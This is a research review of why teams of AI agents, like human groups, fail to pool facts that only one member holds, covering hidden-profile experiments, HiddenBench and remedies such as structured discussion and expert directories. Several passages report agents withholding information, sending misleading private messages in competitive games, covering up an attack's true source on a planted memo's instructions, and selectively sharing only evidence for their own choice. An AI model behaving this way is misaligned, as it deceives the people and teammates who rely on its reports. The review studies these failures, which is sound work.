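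The result for planned silence is more convincing because it doesn't depend on this definition of fabrication. But it holds only if the agents' plans honestly described what they were about to do, and it comes from one model run at low reasoning effort.

### How common is withholding?

These experiments create the conditions for withholding, so they can't show how often it happens in ordinary use. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six experts examined more than 200 records of agent teams working on programming, mathematics and other tasks, and sorted the failures into 14 types. Withholding information made up less than 2 percent of the failures, and 0.85 percent in the October 2025 version of the paper. Failing to ask for clarification was several times as common. Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues found something similar in the call center, where sales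 workers knew useful things that nobody had asked them about.

The true rate of withholding could be higher, because omissions are harder to spot than false statements. A reader can notice an omission only by knowing what the agent had seen, and these records average more than 15,000 lines. The label also covers both agents that choose not to share information and agents that don't think to share it.

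*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* reports a much higher figure. Small open models withheld information in 18.5 percent of their conversations on tasks that require collaboration. After training that rewarded sharing, the figure was 18.7 percent, even though the agents disclosed more private information overall. This paper measures withholding as a share of conversations, while the other measures it as a share of failures. If a team makes ten mistakes in a conversation and one of them is withholding, withholding is a tenth of the failures, but the whole conversation counts as one with withholding. Tasks that split information between agents also give them far more chances to withhold.

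Most of this evidence comes from older models. All eight models in the office game date from 2025, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on models from late 2026. The records that Cemri and colleagues studied come from even older models, such as GPT-4o.

The closest evidence on recent models comes from *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), which examines more than 2,500 runs with models including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. The agents in these runs work for different people or organizations, each with its own files, and can communicate only through messages. The main problem was that the lead agent often contacted nobody or filed its report before the replies came in, and unresponsive teammates were a smaller problem.

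Some of these failures look like hiding. A lead agent working on an antitrust case listed an expert's report as "not provided", although another agent had it and the lead agent had never contacted that agent. The recent models also shared too much, for example by pasting in whole files when a teammate needed one fact. Shekkizhar and colleagues show that a team of recent models can fail to share information without any agent refusing a request. They don't estimate how often each failure happens, so their work doesn't show whether refusal has become rarer since 2025.

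Even rare withholding matters if one uncooperative agent can ruin a team's work. Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Subtle Art of Defection* with agents that share a limited resource. Fully cooperative groups survived all 12 rounds without overusing it. When the researchers introduced uncooperative behaviours, groups could collapse within one to seven rounds, and defences based on language models missed some of the behaviours.

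But a greedy agent uses up what the others need, while an agent that withholds a fact does little harm if someone else can supply it. In the office game, each piece of information reaches more agents as the rounds go by. Withholding is more dangerous in the payment example, because only one agent has read the database logs and nobody else can report the lock.

### Competition, retaliation and disguise

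The research on people led to three predictions about agents. The best supported is that competing goals make agents withhold more. In the settlement game, agents that competed sent half as many messages as agents that all had survival as their goal, and planned withholding was about eight times as common. But most of what they withheld was information they could have volunteered, whereas the prediction concerned clear requests. Shi and colleagues did not measure how many of those went unanswered. The agents may also have been following their instructions, since an agent whose only goal is to end with the most resources has not been told to help anyone else find food.

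Competition doesn't always make agents withhold information. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that buyers' agents routinely revealed their private spending policies to the sellers they were negotiating with. Agents can also withhold without competing goals, as o3 did when it bargained with teammates whose revenue it had been told to increase. The earnings board may have made the office game seem like a contest, but hiding the board helped o3 only slightly, and that gain could be due to chance.

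There is less evidence on retaliation. An agent can keep track of who has helped it. In an example from Yadav and colleagues, an agent notes that one teammate "seems trustworthy based on past trades" and that another has stopped responding. The researchers don't report whether agents then refuse teammates who refused them, and nobody else seems to have tested this.

The closest experiment suggests the opposite. In one of the games in Shi's thesis, five agents split a restaurant bill equally, and each announces whether it will order a cheap or an expensive meal before it orders. One copy of Llama 4 Maverick tended to order a cheap meal when the other four agents, all copies of GPT-5.2, said they would, but they ordered expensive meals anyway. Llama earned 0.82 points per round and the others 2.37. The gap lasted for all ten rounds, even though every agent saw the results and rated the others'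 trustworthiness after each round. In a similar group with Claude Opus 4.6, Llama gave the other agents an average trust score of about 1.5 out of 5 but kept cooperating. People in Llama's position would probably have stopped much sooner. However, this game was about broken promises, and agents might behave differently when they can punish a specific teammate by not answering.

None of these studies sorts refusals by form, so we also don't know whether agents disguise their refusals more often than they openly say no. There are hints that they disguise some. Competing agents in the settlement game were misleading in 44 percent of private messages but only 16 percent of public ones, although there were just 87 private messages. Some agents will also cover something up when told to. In security scenarios, Shekkizhar and colleagues gave an agent a private memo with a false story about an attack.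 The agent then received proof of which computer the attack had come from, but it reported the wrong one, as the memo required.

Other false excuses were mistakes. One agent said it had no access to the web because its browser tool was switched off, although it could have fetched the page with a script. If Maria said something similar about her backup job, a colleague might reasonably suspect her of pretending. Shekkizhar and colleagues could tell that the agent was wrong about its own abilities only because they had logs of what it could do.

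## Why do groups of people overlook what only one member knows?

Groups tend to discuss what all their members already know, so a fact that only one person knows may never come up, even when nobody is hiding anything. This is partly chance, because a fact that four people know has four chances of coming up. People also stick to the opinions they formed before the meeting, and they are more willing to repeat a fact that someone else can confirm. Some people withhold facts on purpose when they compete, though that may not be what leads to a bad decision.

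### A hiring decision with ten facts

Suppose Maria's firm wants a second engineer, and four interviewers have to choose between Ana and Ben. Together, the interviewers know ten equally important facts about the candidates.

| Who knows it | In favour of Ana | In favour of Ben |
|---|---|---|
| All four | Has run a payment system; writes clean code | Good degree; six years' experience; friendly in the interview; can start on Monday |
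| Only interviewer 1 | Halved the outages in her last job | |
| Only interviewer 2 | Knows the firm's database software | |
| Only interviewer 3 | Has trained two junior engineers | |
| Only interviewer 4 | Her former boss would rehire her | |

Each interviewer knows four facts in favour of Ben and three in favour of Ana, so all of them prefer Ben before they meet. But there are six facts in favour of Ana in total. The facts in the first row are shared information, which every member has before the discussion, and the others are unshared information, which only one member has. In a task like this, called a hidden profile, the shared facts favour the wrong option, and the group can see which option is right only if its members pool their unshared facts.

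Stasser and Titus (1985) introduced this kind of task in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. Groups of four students chose between three imaginary candidates for student body president. The best candidate had eight good points and four bad ones, while each of his rivals had four of each. In 18 groups, every member read every point. In the other 38, each member read all of the best candidate's bad points but only two of his good ones, along with all four of a rival's good points and at most one of that rival's bad ones. The researchers warned everyone that other members might have different information. They collected the descriptions before the discussion, so the students had to rely on memory.

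The best candidate won in 83 percent of the groups with full information and 18 percent of those with divided information. In one version of the experiment, every member's information favoured the same rival, and discussion raised his support from 61 percent of the students to 75 percent. Seven groups with divided information chose the best candidate, but each happened to include at least two members who preferred him before the discussion.

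### How much can chance explain?

In 1987, Stasser and Titus proposed an explanation that requires no bad motives, which Toma, Vasiljevic and colleagues (2012) describe in a French review, *Le traitement motivé de l'information dans la prise de décision en groupe*. A group discusses a fact if at least one member mentions it. Suppose that *n* members know a fact and each of them mentions it with probability *p*, regardless of what the others do. The probability that all of them stay silent is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability that the fact comes up is

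1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Only one person can mention an unshared fact, so the probability that it comes up is *p*. If *p* is 0.3, any given shared fact about Ben comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 0.76, while Ana's good reference comes up with probability 0.30.

Adding people doesn't make an unshared fact more likely to come up. With eight interviewers, the chance that a shared fact comes up rises to 0.94, but the chance for an unshared one stays at 0.30. This fits the research that *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* summarizes, in which larger groups talked longer and covered more of the shared information, but not necessarily more of the unshared information. Making each person more likely to speak up does help. If *p* is 0.8, nearly every shared fact comes up, and so do four out of five unshared ones.

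The model assumes that members are independent and equally talkative, though in a real meeting one remark prompts another. It also covers only whether a fact comes up, not whether anyone believes it or changes their mind.

Chance alone can't explain why the rival gained support in the experiment. The unshared facts about the best candidate were all good, and none of those about the rival were, so anything new that students heard about either should have helped the best candidate. Stasser and Titus suggested in 1985 that people also favour facts that support their existing preference. After the discussion, students in the groups with divided information remembered more good points about the winner than before, although most of them had read those points at the start.

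### Why new facts change few minds

Sharing every fact may not be enough for a group to choose correctly. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) tested individuals instead of groups. Each participant read partial information about job candidates, then the record of a discussion in which every fact came up. People who had started with the wrong preference still hardly ever found the right candidate, because they judged the new facts in light of that preference. Similarly, the orchestrator in the payment example might still blame the network after someone pasted the database log into its context.

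Knowing what others prefer makes people more likely to overlook information that only one member has. *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'*, a review by Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), describes two experiments by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt. In the first, 28 percent of people who read the preferences of fictitious colleagues solved the task, compared with 61 percent of those who saw no preferences. In the second, groups met face to face, and 40 percent of those that exchanged facts before preferences found the right option, compared with 7 percent of those that exchanged preferences first.

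People may also get a social reward for saying what others already know or believe. Nicholson and colleagues describe a study in which participants exchanged information with a fictitious partner. Participants rated the partner more favourably when the partner's facts supported their own preference. When they received such positive feedback themselves, they thought themselves more competent and went on to mention more facts of the same sort, which in a hidden profile are mostly shared facts.

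An unshared fact is also at a disadvantage because nobody else can vouch for it. Toma and colleagues report that in groups of four, members repeated a fact twice as often when two people had known it from the start as when only one had. They see this as evidence that people prefer facts that someone else can confirm. But chance could produce much of this difference, since two people who know a fact well have two chances to bring it up again. If each has a 0.3 probability of doing so, the probability that at least one does is 0.51, compared with 0.30 when only one person knows the fact.

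Repetition affects people's judgment, whatever the reason for it. Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018) found in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* that repeated facts swayed people even after an explicit warning to ignore the repetition. Repetition also swayed them when it came from the same speaker, and so added no confirmation from anyone else. If the interviewers mention Ben's degree five times, it may therefore count for more than it should.

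### Withholding to win

Most of this research assumes that group members want to help each other. Toma and Butera (2009) questioned this assumption in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, with groups of three who had to work out who had caused a car accident. Each member's unique clues pointed to a different suspect. For example, the clue that the culprit was a man led one member to suspect a Mr X, but it also cleared the woman whom another member suspected. The group could identify the real culprit, Mr X's son, only by combining their clues. The materials showed members which clues were theirs alone, so they knew what they were keeping back.

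The researchers told some groups to find the culprit and told others that it was also important to be the first to find him. Members of the competing groups withheld more of their unshared clues, but the difference for shared clues was not significant. They were also more reluctant to drop their first suspect, and their groups solved the case less often. A second experiment repeated these results and linked both the withholding and the reluctance to mistrust. ERIM's *Effects of Competition on Strategic Information Sharing and Use in Group Decision-Making*, the abstract of a talk, reports the same withholding across five studies that created competition in different ways.

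This looks like hoarding, but it does not seem to be why the groups missed the right answer. In Toma and Butera's statistical analysis, members' reluctance to give up their first suspect explained the worse decisions, rather than how much information they shared.

Toma and colleagues suggest that competitive motives also explain why people fail to share in ordinary hidden-profile experiments. This is possible, since people in any group may want to look clever or get their own way, but deliberate withholding is unlikely to be the main cause when people share a goal. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008) paid participants for choosing the best candidate and rated every fact, which left little room for differences in taste. Anyone who withheld a useful fact made the money harder to earn, yet the groups found the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

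### Results across many studies

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) pooled 65 hidden-profile studies. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony*, they found groups eight times less likely to reach the best decision in a hidden profile than when every member had all the information. Nicholson and colleagues report that, in the same analysis, decision quality correlated at 0.56 with the proportion of unshared facts a group mentioned, but at only 0.25 with the share of the discussion it spent on unshared facts. A long conversation about Ben's degree therefore need not hurt Ana, as long as all four of her unshared facts also come up.

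In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Members talked more about facts they all knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combines 72 studies of almost 4,800 groups and includes tasks without a hidden profile. Sharing information correlated with team performance at 0.42 overall. The correlation was 0.50 for bringing up facts that not everyone knew and 0.32 for talking openly in general. The overall correlation was only 0.21 in studies that used objective measures of performance, such as profits or simulation scores, so some of the apparent benefit may come from people's impressions of how well a team did.

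Groups strongly favored shared facts, with a correlation of 0.69 between how widely a fact was known and how much groups discussed it. The correlation was 0.86 on questions of judgment that have no provably right answer, though that figure comes from only four studies. Teams whose members differed also tended to share less than teams whose members were alike, even though they had the most to gain from sharing.

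These correlations don't prove that bringing up unshared facts causes better decisions. Researchers usually control what each person knows but not what they say, and a capable group may both share more and judge better.

### What helps?

One remedy is to make sure people know who is expert in what. Psychologists call this shared understanding transactive memory. If everyone knows that interviewer 2 is the database specialist, someone will probably ask her whether the candidates know the firm's software. Toma and colleagues review several experiments in which groups that recognized each member's area of expertise brought up more unshared facts and found the right option more often. Members also remembered more of these facts afterwards, which suggests that they accepted an expert's word for something they couldn't confirm.

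Assigning expert roles can backfire when people compete. In another experiment by Toma and colleagues, the roles led cooperating groups to mention more unshared facts but competing groups to mention fewer. The competing experts seemed to feel threatened by each other's competence and rated themselves above the others, and those who felt more superior shared less.

Disagreement can also help, but the kind matters. Stasser and Titus split members' initial support between two wrong candidates, hoping conflict would make them examine the facts more thoroughly. Only 12 percent of these groups found the best candidate, compared with 24 percent of groups in which most members favoured the same wrong candidate, a difference that could be due to chance. But Nicholson and colleagues cite an experiment by Brodbeck and others in which real dissent from a minority improved the exchange of information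 and the decision.

Assigning people to disagree is less reliable than real disagreement. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Information sampling and group decision making*, assigned each member of a group to argue for a different candidate. These groups discussed more facts, both shared and unshared, but did not make better decisions. In another experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but reported more personal friction. An assigned advocate may bring out facts without persuading anyone, because the others know she is only following the researchers' instructions. A member who really prefers Ana has her own reasons, so she is harder to dismiss.

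Organizers can also structure the discussion, for example by telling members to go through all the information before they decide. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found a correlation of 0.41 between structure and information sharing across 13 studies. One such structure requires only a rule that members exchange facts before preferences. Nicholson and colleagues tested another, in which groups imagined that their hiring decision had gone badly wrong, thought of reasons, and reconsidered. Both their exchange of information and their decisions improved.

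Some simple measures have a weaker record. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992), Stasser and Stewart told some groups that a murder mystery contained enough evidence to identify the culprit and told others that it did not. The groups that expected a definite answer shared more information and solved the mystery more often, but several later studies did not reproduce this result. In an experiment that Nicholson and colleagues mention, making groups answerable to an outside audience improved neither sharing nor decisions.

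### Are groups of strangers a fair test?

Most of the groups in these laboratory experiments were made up of students who had just met, had nothing at stake and would never work together again. Colleagues know each other's strengths and can raise a forgotten fact the next day, so they may overlook less than the students did.

There is some evidence that groups use scattered information better when some members already know each other. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups to identify a suspect from a set of clues. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues. When members had different clues, groups of acquaintances did better than groups of strangers, and so did groups of two acquaintances and a stranger. The acquaintances pooled their information, whereas the strangers combined their separate opinions.

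But the problem persists among people who know each other. Studies of medical teams have also found that members more readily bring up information they all have than information only one of them has. The sales agents in the call-center experiment were colleagues too, yet they needed prompting to ask each other for advice. Sharing information also helps outside artificial puzzles. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found correlations of about 0.36 between sharing and performance on tasks without a hidden profile.

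A better reason for caution is that researchers design these tasks so that the first impression is wrong. In ordinary hiring, the candidate everyone prefers at the start may usually be the best one, in which case overlooking a few facts does little harm. The experiments show how badly groups do when they face a hidden profile, but not how often groups face one at work.

### Predictions for teams of AI agents

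If agents behave like these groups, shared facts will dominate their discussions. Researchers can test this by dividing the facts among the agents in one team and giving every agent in a second team all of them. If the second team's agents still prefer Ben with all ten facts in their context, the problem is judgment rather than sharing. Under the sampling model, adding agents should make shared facts more likely to come up, but not unshared ones. Unlike the students, who had to give back their descriptions, agents can reread the facts as long as these remain in their context. But copies of one model that read the same shared facts will probably form the same early preference, so a team may start with little disagreement.

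Agents should do better if they know who knows what. Researchers could test this by giving one team a directory of which agent has read which files, and giving another team the same facts and communication channels but no directory. If agents resemble people in this respect, the directory should help most when they have a common goal, and it could make them share less when they compete.

A dissenter should help too, especially one with its own evidence for the right option. Researchers can compare an agent whose files led it to prefer Ana with one that has the same files as its teammates but was told to argue for her. If agents respond as people do, the agent that actually prefers Ana should improve the team's decisions more reliably.

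## Do groups of AI agents overlook what only one member knows?

Most groups of AI agents do badly on hidden-profile tasks. Their members usually choose well when each has all the facts, but when the facts are divided among them, they tend to agree on whichever option their shared information favours. This happens mainly because nobody mentions the decisive facts, and a simple rule about what to say in each round fixes much of the problem. Even without such a rule, at least one recent model does far better than older ones.

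### A village with three ways out

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) presents HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one task, four agents play the leaders of a village that has to evacuate to West City, East Town or North Hill after heavy rain.

| Who knows it | Fact |
|---|---|
| All four | West City lies across a bridge, and its hotels are ready with supplies |
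| All four | East Town lies beyond a tunnel and offers shelter and volunteers |
| All four | North Hill has a school that lacks privacy; a driveway and walking trails lead there, but a mudslide blocks the trails |
| Only agent 1 | The river is just below the bridge |
| Only agent 2 | A dam upstream is about to release water |
| Only agent 3 | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel |
| Only agent 4 | A massive fire blocks the supply truck |

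North Hill is the right choice, though it looks like the worst. The river and the dam together mean the bridge will flood, and the truck and the fire together mean the tunnel is blocked, so only the driveway to North Hill is still open.

This is harder than the choice between Ana and Ben. Each interviewer could see that her own fact was a reason to choose Ana, but agent 3 has no reason to think a truck matters until somebody mentions the fire. Also, nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

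Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks themselves and adapted five from experiments with people. GPT-4.1 wrote 200 more, of which the researchers kept 57. They kept a task only if GPT-4.1 agents got it right at least 80 percent of the time with all the facts, and at most 20 percent of the time before discussion, when each agent had only its own share. Groups therefore start with low accuracy by design, and the important measure is how much discussion improves it.

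Across 15 models, only 30.1 percent of agents chose the right option after discussion, compared with 80.7 percent of single agents that had all the facts from the start. Results varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from about 22 percent before discussion to 67 percent after it, while GPT-5 Nano did not improve.

### People and GPT-4.1 on the same tasks

Li and colleagues also recruited 24 groups of four people for three of the tasks, including the evacuation. Each group chatted for 15 minutes. Each person earned a dollar for a correct answer and another dollar if the whole group got it right, so nobody had a financial reason to withhold information.

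| | Right before discussion | Right after discussion | Right with all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

The two groups had different starting points and ceilings, so comparing how much of that distance each covered through discussion is fairer than comparing their scores afterward alone. People gained 26 points out of a possible 48, or 54 percent, while GPT-4.1 gained 22.5 out of a possible 72.5, or 31 percent. GPT-4.1 reasoned better than people when it had all the facts, but it lost more when the facts were spread across the group.

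These percentages are rough because they come from only three tasks. They are also a poor guide to agents in general, since Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 59 percent of the distance on the full set of 65 tasks, about as much as people did on their three.

### Where the facts get lost

A group can fail because nobody mentions the dam, or because somebody does and the others don't see what it means. To separate these explanations, Li and colleagues had software add everything each agent knew to its first message. On 18 of the tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 4 to 93 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17 to 98 percent, so the agents could usually work out the answer once they had all the facts.

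A second change gave each group a secretary, an extra agent that summarized in every round what the others had disclosed. GPT-4.1 reached only 24 percent, presumably because the secretary could not summarize facts that nobody had disclosed. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71 percent, so some groups lose track of facts already mentioned.

The starting scores in these tests are strangely low. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55 percent on all 65 tasks but 17 percent on these 18, 15 of which were chosen at random. Such a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so the baseline runs may have differed in some other way. The gain from forced disclosure is large even when measured from 55 percent, but the gains from milder remedies may be smaller than they look.

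Asking agents to share everything they know works less well than forcing them to. On three tasks, instructing the agents to share all information raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23 to 47 percent, and telling them that others might have different information raised it to 37 percent. Both results suggest that part of the problem was that the agents hadn't thought to share, since telling them that their teammates know different things would help little if they were unwilling.

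Part of the remaining loss may come from the rules of the discussion. Under the standard prompt, agents must keep each response to one or two sentences. An agent in the evacuation task has seven shared facts and one unshared fact, and it can't tell which is which. If it picks two of the eight at random for its first message, it has a one in four chance of including the unshared one. It can add more in later rounds, but by then the group may be leaning towards West City. GPT-4.1 did best with 15 rounds of discussion and worse with 20, but scores varied so much between runs that the drop could be chance.

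Longer messages help in other settings. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses team problems built from real contracts, company filings, medical papers and computer code. Raising the limit on each message from 32 tokens, about a sentence, to 128 increased GPT-5.5's success on legal problems from 55 to 79 percent. A limit of 256 tokens brought no further gain.

Facts that agents leave out of their first message tend to stay unshared. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, agents based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, disclosed 61 percent of their private HiddenBench facts in their first message and 69 percent by the end. Only about a fifth of the facts they left out at first came up later. Training that rewarded useful sharing raised the share disclosed by the end to 74 percent and the groups' accuracy from 64 to 75 percent.

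So shared facts do dominate the decisions these groups reach, as predicted. It is less clear whether they also take up more of the conversation, because these experiments mostly count correct answers or disclosed private facts, not how often each kind of fact comes up. The sampling model would predict some imbalance in the conversation even if every agent were fully willing to share.

Repetition may make groups of agents more likely to overlook what only one member knows. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) reports that a model deciding on behalf of a group gives extra weight to facts labelled as coming from many agents. People are swayed by repeated facts too. For agents, repetition is a poor guide because four copies of a model that read the same briefing provide no more confirmation than one.

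The simplest remedy is to structure the discussion. Li and colleagues had each agent spend two rounds naming one or two facts that bear on the decision and one reason why the current favourite might be wrong. Each agent then summarized the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. GPT-4.1 reached 80 percent this way, Gemini 2.5 Flash 73 percent and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 74 percent, though no one had told the agents that their information differed. Exchanging facts before preferences helps people in much the same way.

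In all these tests, each agent receives its decisive fact in a short list. In the payment example, the subagent has to notice the lock among thousands of log lines before it can decide whether to report it. Park and colleagues measured both steps with eight models. Splitting the decisive facts among a team lowered success by 22.9 percentage points compared with giving them all to one model. When the agents had to find the same facts in source documents, success fell by another 19.9 points. HiddenBench therefore probably understates how much a team doing real work would overlook.

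### Do larger groups do worse?

Li and colleagues conclude that failures get worse as groups grow, and warn developers against adding agents in the hope of pooling more information. Their results for GPT-4.1 somewhat support this.

| Agents | Tasks | Right before discussion | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 17% | 51% |
| 4 | 58 | 7% | 32% |
| 5 | 5 | 12% | 18% |
| 6 | 5 | 9% | 28% |
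| 7 | 5 | 2% | 2% |

But groups of different sizes worked on different tasks, and each of the larger sizes had only five tasks, so a single unusually hard one could change the result for that size by many points. Groups of six also did better than groups of five.

Larger groups also had more unshared facts to pool, because every agent holds at least one and the generated tasks are supposed to need all of them. Suppose each agent holds one such fact, and each fact has an independent 80 percent chance of being mentioned. Three agents would then mention all their facts in 51 percent of discussions, but seven agents would do so in only 21 percent. The larger group would do worse even if its members were just as forthcoming. A fairer test would keep the task and its facts the same and add agents that hold only the shared facts.

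Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) come closer to this in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*. They gave the relevant knowledge to one agent and varied the team size from two to four to eight, keeping the same three tasks and four rounds of discussion. Larger teams fell further behind the informed agent on every task. An expert's opinion is one of two in the smallest team and one of eight in the largest, where the others can outvote it more easily.

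Extra members can also make a group's decisions worse by what they say. In one set of tax problems, Park and colleagues gave some agents documents but none of the decisive facts, and had all the agents answer at the same time. The final decision was right 21 percent of the time. When the researchers deleted those agents' messages and reran only the final decision, it was right 69 percent of the time. They could not tell whether the messages were misleading or just made the transcript too long.

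So the warning about larger groups is reasonable when the added agents know nothing useful, but it has weaker support when each new agent brings a fact the group needs.

### What one newer model changes

The models in HiddenBench are from 2025 or earlier. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* reported a similar test on several Claude models. Groups of four agents chose between two options in decisions such as hiring, investing or buying property. Over 400 episodes per model, the better option won a majority of the votes in about 85 percent of episodes for groups of Mythos 5 and in 17 to 36 percent for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

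Groups choosing between two options can score far below the 50 percent expected from guessing, mainly because a group that discusses only the shared facts will choose wrongly almost every time.

The voting rule also lowers the scores, because a majority of four agents requires at least three votes. If all four voted by coin toss, the right option would get three or more votes in 5 out of 16 cases, or 31 percent. The wrong option would win equally often, and the rest would be ties. If ties count as failures, random voting scores 31 percent. Some of the weaker models scored close to that.

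Anthropic concludes that more intelligent models do better on this test, but Li and colleagues had found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when given all the information reliably predicts how well groups of that model do. In their results, versions of GPT-5 were not clearly better than the much smaller GPT-4.1 Mini.

Mythos 5's result refutes the stronger claim that better models will never solve the problem, but it doesn't show what made the difference. Mythos 5 reached 85 percent and the other models 36 percent or below, which looks more like a jump than a steady rise. All these models come from one company, which may have changed how it trains them to work with others. The improvement in Qwen3-8B shows that training can help a model share information without making the model larger.

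Being good at reasoning alone can even hinder a model in group discussion. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, tested nine models in August and September 2026. Models that reason at length before answering tended to share the evidence that supported their own choice and withhold the evidence for the right one. The older and weaker GPT-4o-mini shared more of the decisive evidence and gained more from discussion, although it was worse at using that evidence. The selective sharing resembles the preference psychologists find in people for facts that support what they already think, except that here it affects what agents say as well as how they judge what they hear.

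Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the format of a discussion can matter as much as the model. Groups of Qwen3-8B agents scored 64 percent on HiddenBench before any special training, twice the average of the 15 models that Li and colleagues tested, but the Qwen groups had only five rounds of discussion and decided by majority vote.

### Does it help to know who knows what?

Groups of people bring up more unshared facts when they know each member's area of expertise. Pappu and colleagues tested this on teams of four AI agents, using Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024. In two tasks, the teams ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the moon or a fire on a yacht. In a third task, they ranked candidates for student body president, and the shared facts pointed to the wrong ranking, as in the experiment by Stasser and Titus.

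The researchers either gave the special knowledge to one agent or split it among several. They told some teams who the experts were. The table shows the percentage by which the team's ranking error exceeded the expert's.

| Task | One expert, not named | One expert, named | Several experts, not named | Several experts, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 79 | 82 | 113 | 110 |
| Yacht | 56 | 59 | 50 | 42 |
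| Student president | 99 | 74 | 66 | 17 |

Naming the experts made a large difference only in the student election with its facts divided among the agents. This was the only true hidden profile, and research on people would lead us to expect an effect there. Each agent was the expert on one candidate, so its teammates knew which agent to listen to about each candidate, and they had little knowledge of their own to weigh against what the expert said. The improvement is only about twice its standard error, so it is quite uncertain.

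In the survival tasks, every agent already had opinions about what is useful on the moon. In one conversation, the named expert explained that a portable heater isn't very useful because the crew is on the sunlit side and their suits control the temperature. A teammate agreed, but then proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more did worse on the moon and election tasks, and teams whose members deferred to the expert did better. Pappu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that human teams, by contrast, usually perform as well as their best member once they know who that is.

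The same paper also reports that teams fell 6 to 41 percent short of their experts on five difficult question sets, such as graduate-level science. The "expert" here is whichever model does best on each question, an ideal that no single model reaches. Compared with the best single model, teams that didn't know who the expert was did slightly worse on four sets and clearly worse on the fifth, a set of mathematics problems. When the researchers named the expert for each question, the teams beat the best single model on four sets and came within half a point of it on the other.

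A directory can also help agents ask better questions. In many of the problems by Park and colleagues, a coordinating agent chose which agent would speak and asked it a question. In finance problems where one agent held nearly all the decisive facts, almost every agent that needed to speak did so, but the coordinator often asked about only part of what the agent knew. The team then did much worse than a team whose members took turns speaking.

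The researchers replayed these discussions, adding a list of the topics the chosen agent had evidence on and an instruction to report on each. This removed more than half of the extra loss. Replacing the coordinator's question with "It is your turn to contribute" removed all of it. In the payment example, the orchestrator might do better to ask the database agent what it found than whether the database is healthy.

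An orchestrator without a directory can still guess who has something to add. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, describe a controller that steers a discussion between agents. If messages become repetitive, it asks the agent that has spoken least for a fact that hasn't come up. If opinions diverge, it asks the agent that disagrees most to explain its evidence. Across 12 models, the controller improved decisions on tasks like those in HiddenBench, and some groups did better than agents that had all the facts from the start. The method takes a lot of extra computation because it tries out possible next steps before choosing one.

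The prediction holds up fairly well for hidden profiles, but agents may know who the expert is and still average its opinion with everyone else's. Assigned expertise made competing people share less, and nobody seems to have tested whether a directory has the same effect on competing agents.

### Does a dissenter help?

Li and colleagues instructed some agents in groups of four to take a dissenting stance. With GPT-4.1, one dissenter raised accuracy on three tasks from 23 to 49 percent, but three dissenters brought it back down to 24. One dissenter raised GPT-5 Mini's accuracy from 0 to 28 percent but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89 to 31. Accuracy is the share of agents that answer correctly, so one dissenter's wrong vote can lower it by at most 25 points. Other Gemini agents must also have switched to a wrong answer, or never found the right one during the discussion.

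A developer therefore can't expect a dissenter to improve every team. An agent that objects on principle may break up a premature agreement, but it adds little to a team that was already sharing its facts.

Real dissent depends on whether an agent voices its disagreement and whether the others reconsider. Mansuri and colleagues describe this with a simple model that tracks only whether each agent's answer is right or wrong. It has three quantities:

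- *c* is the probability that an agent that disagrees with the majority publicly states the majority's answer anyway.
- *a* is the probability that an agent that does this also adopts the majority's answer privately.
- *γ* is the rate at which visible disagreement corrects wrong answers, minus the rate at which it spoils right ones.

Suppose nearly everyone is wrong. In each round, the small minority with the right answer is multiplied by

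1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*

The second term is the loss from agents that give in, and the third is the gain from agents that speak up. The minority grows only if the gain is larger than the loss, which means that *c* has to be below

*c\** = *γ* / (*γ* + *a*)

For example, this limit is about 0.55 when *γ* is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5. The minority then grows by 16 percent per round if agents suppress their disagreement 40 percent of the time, but if they suppress it 70 percent of the time, the minority shrinks by 17 percent per round and the group stays wrong.

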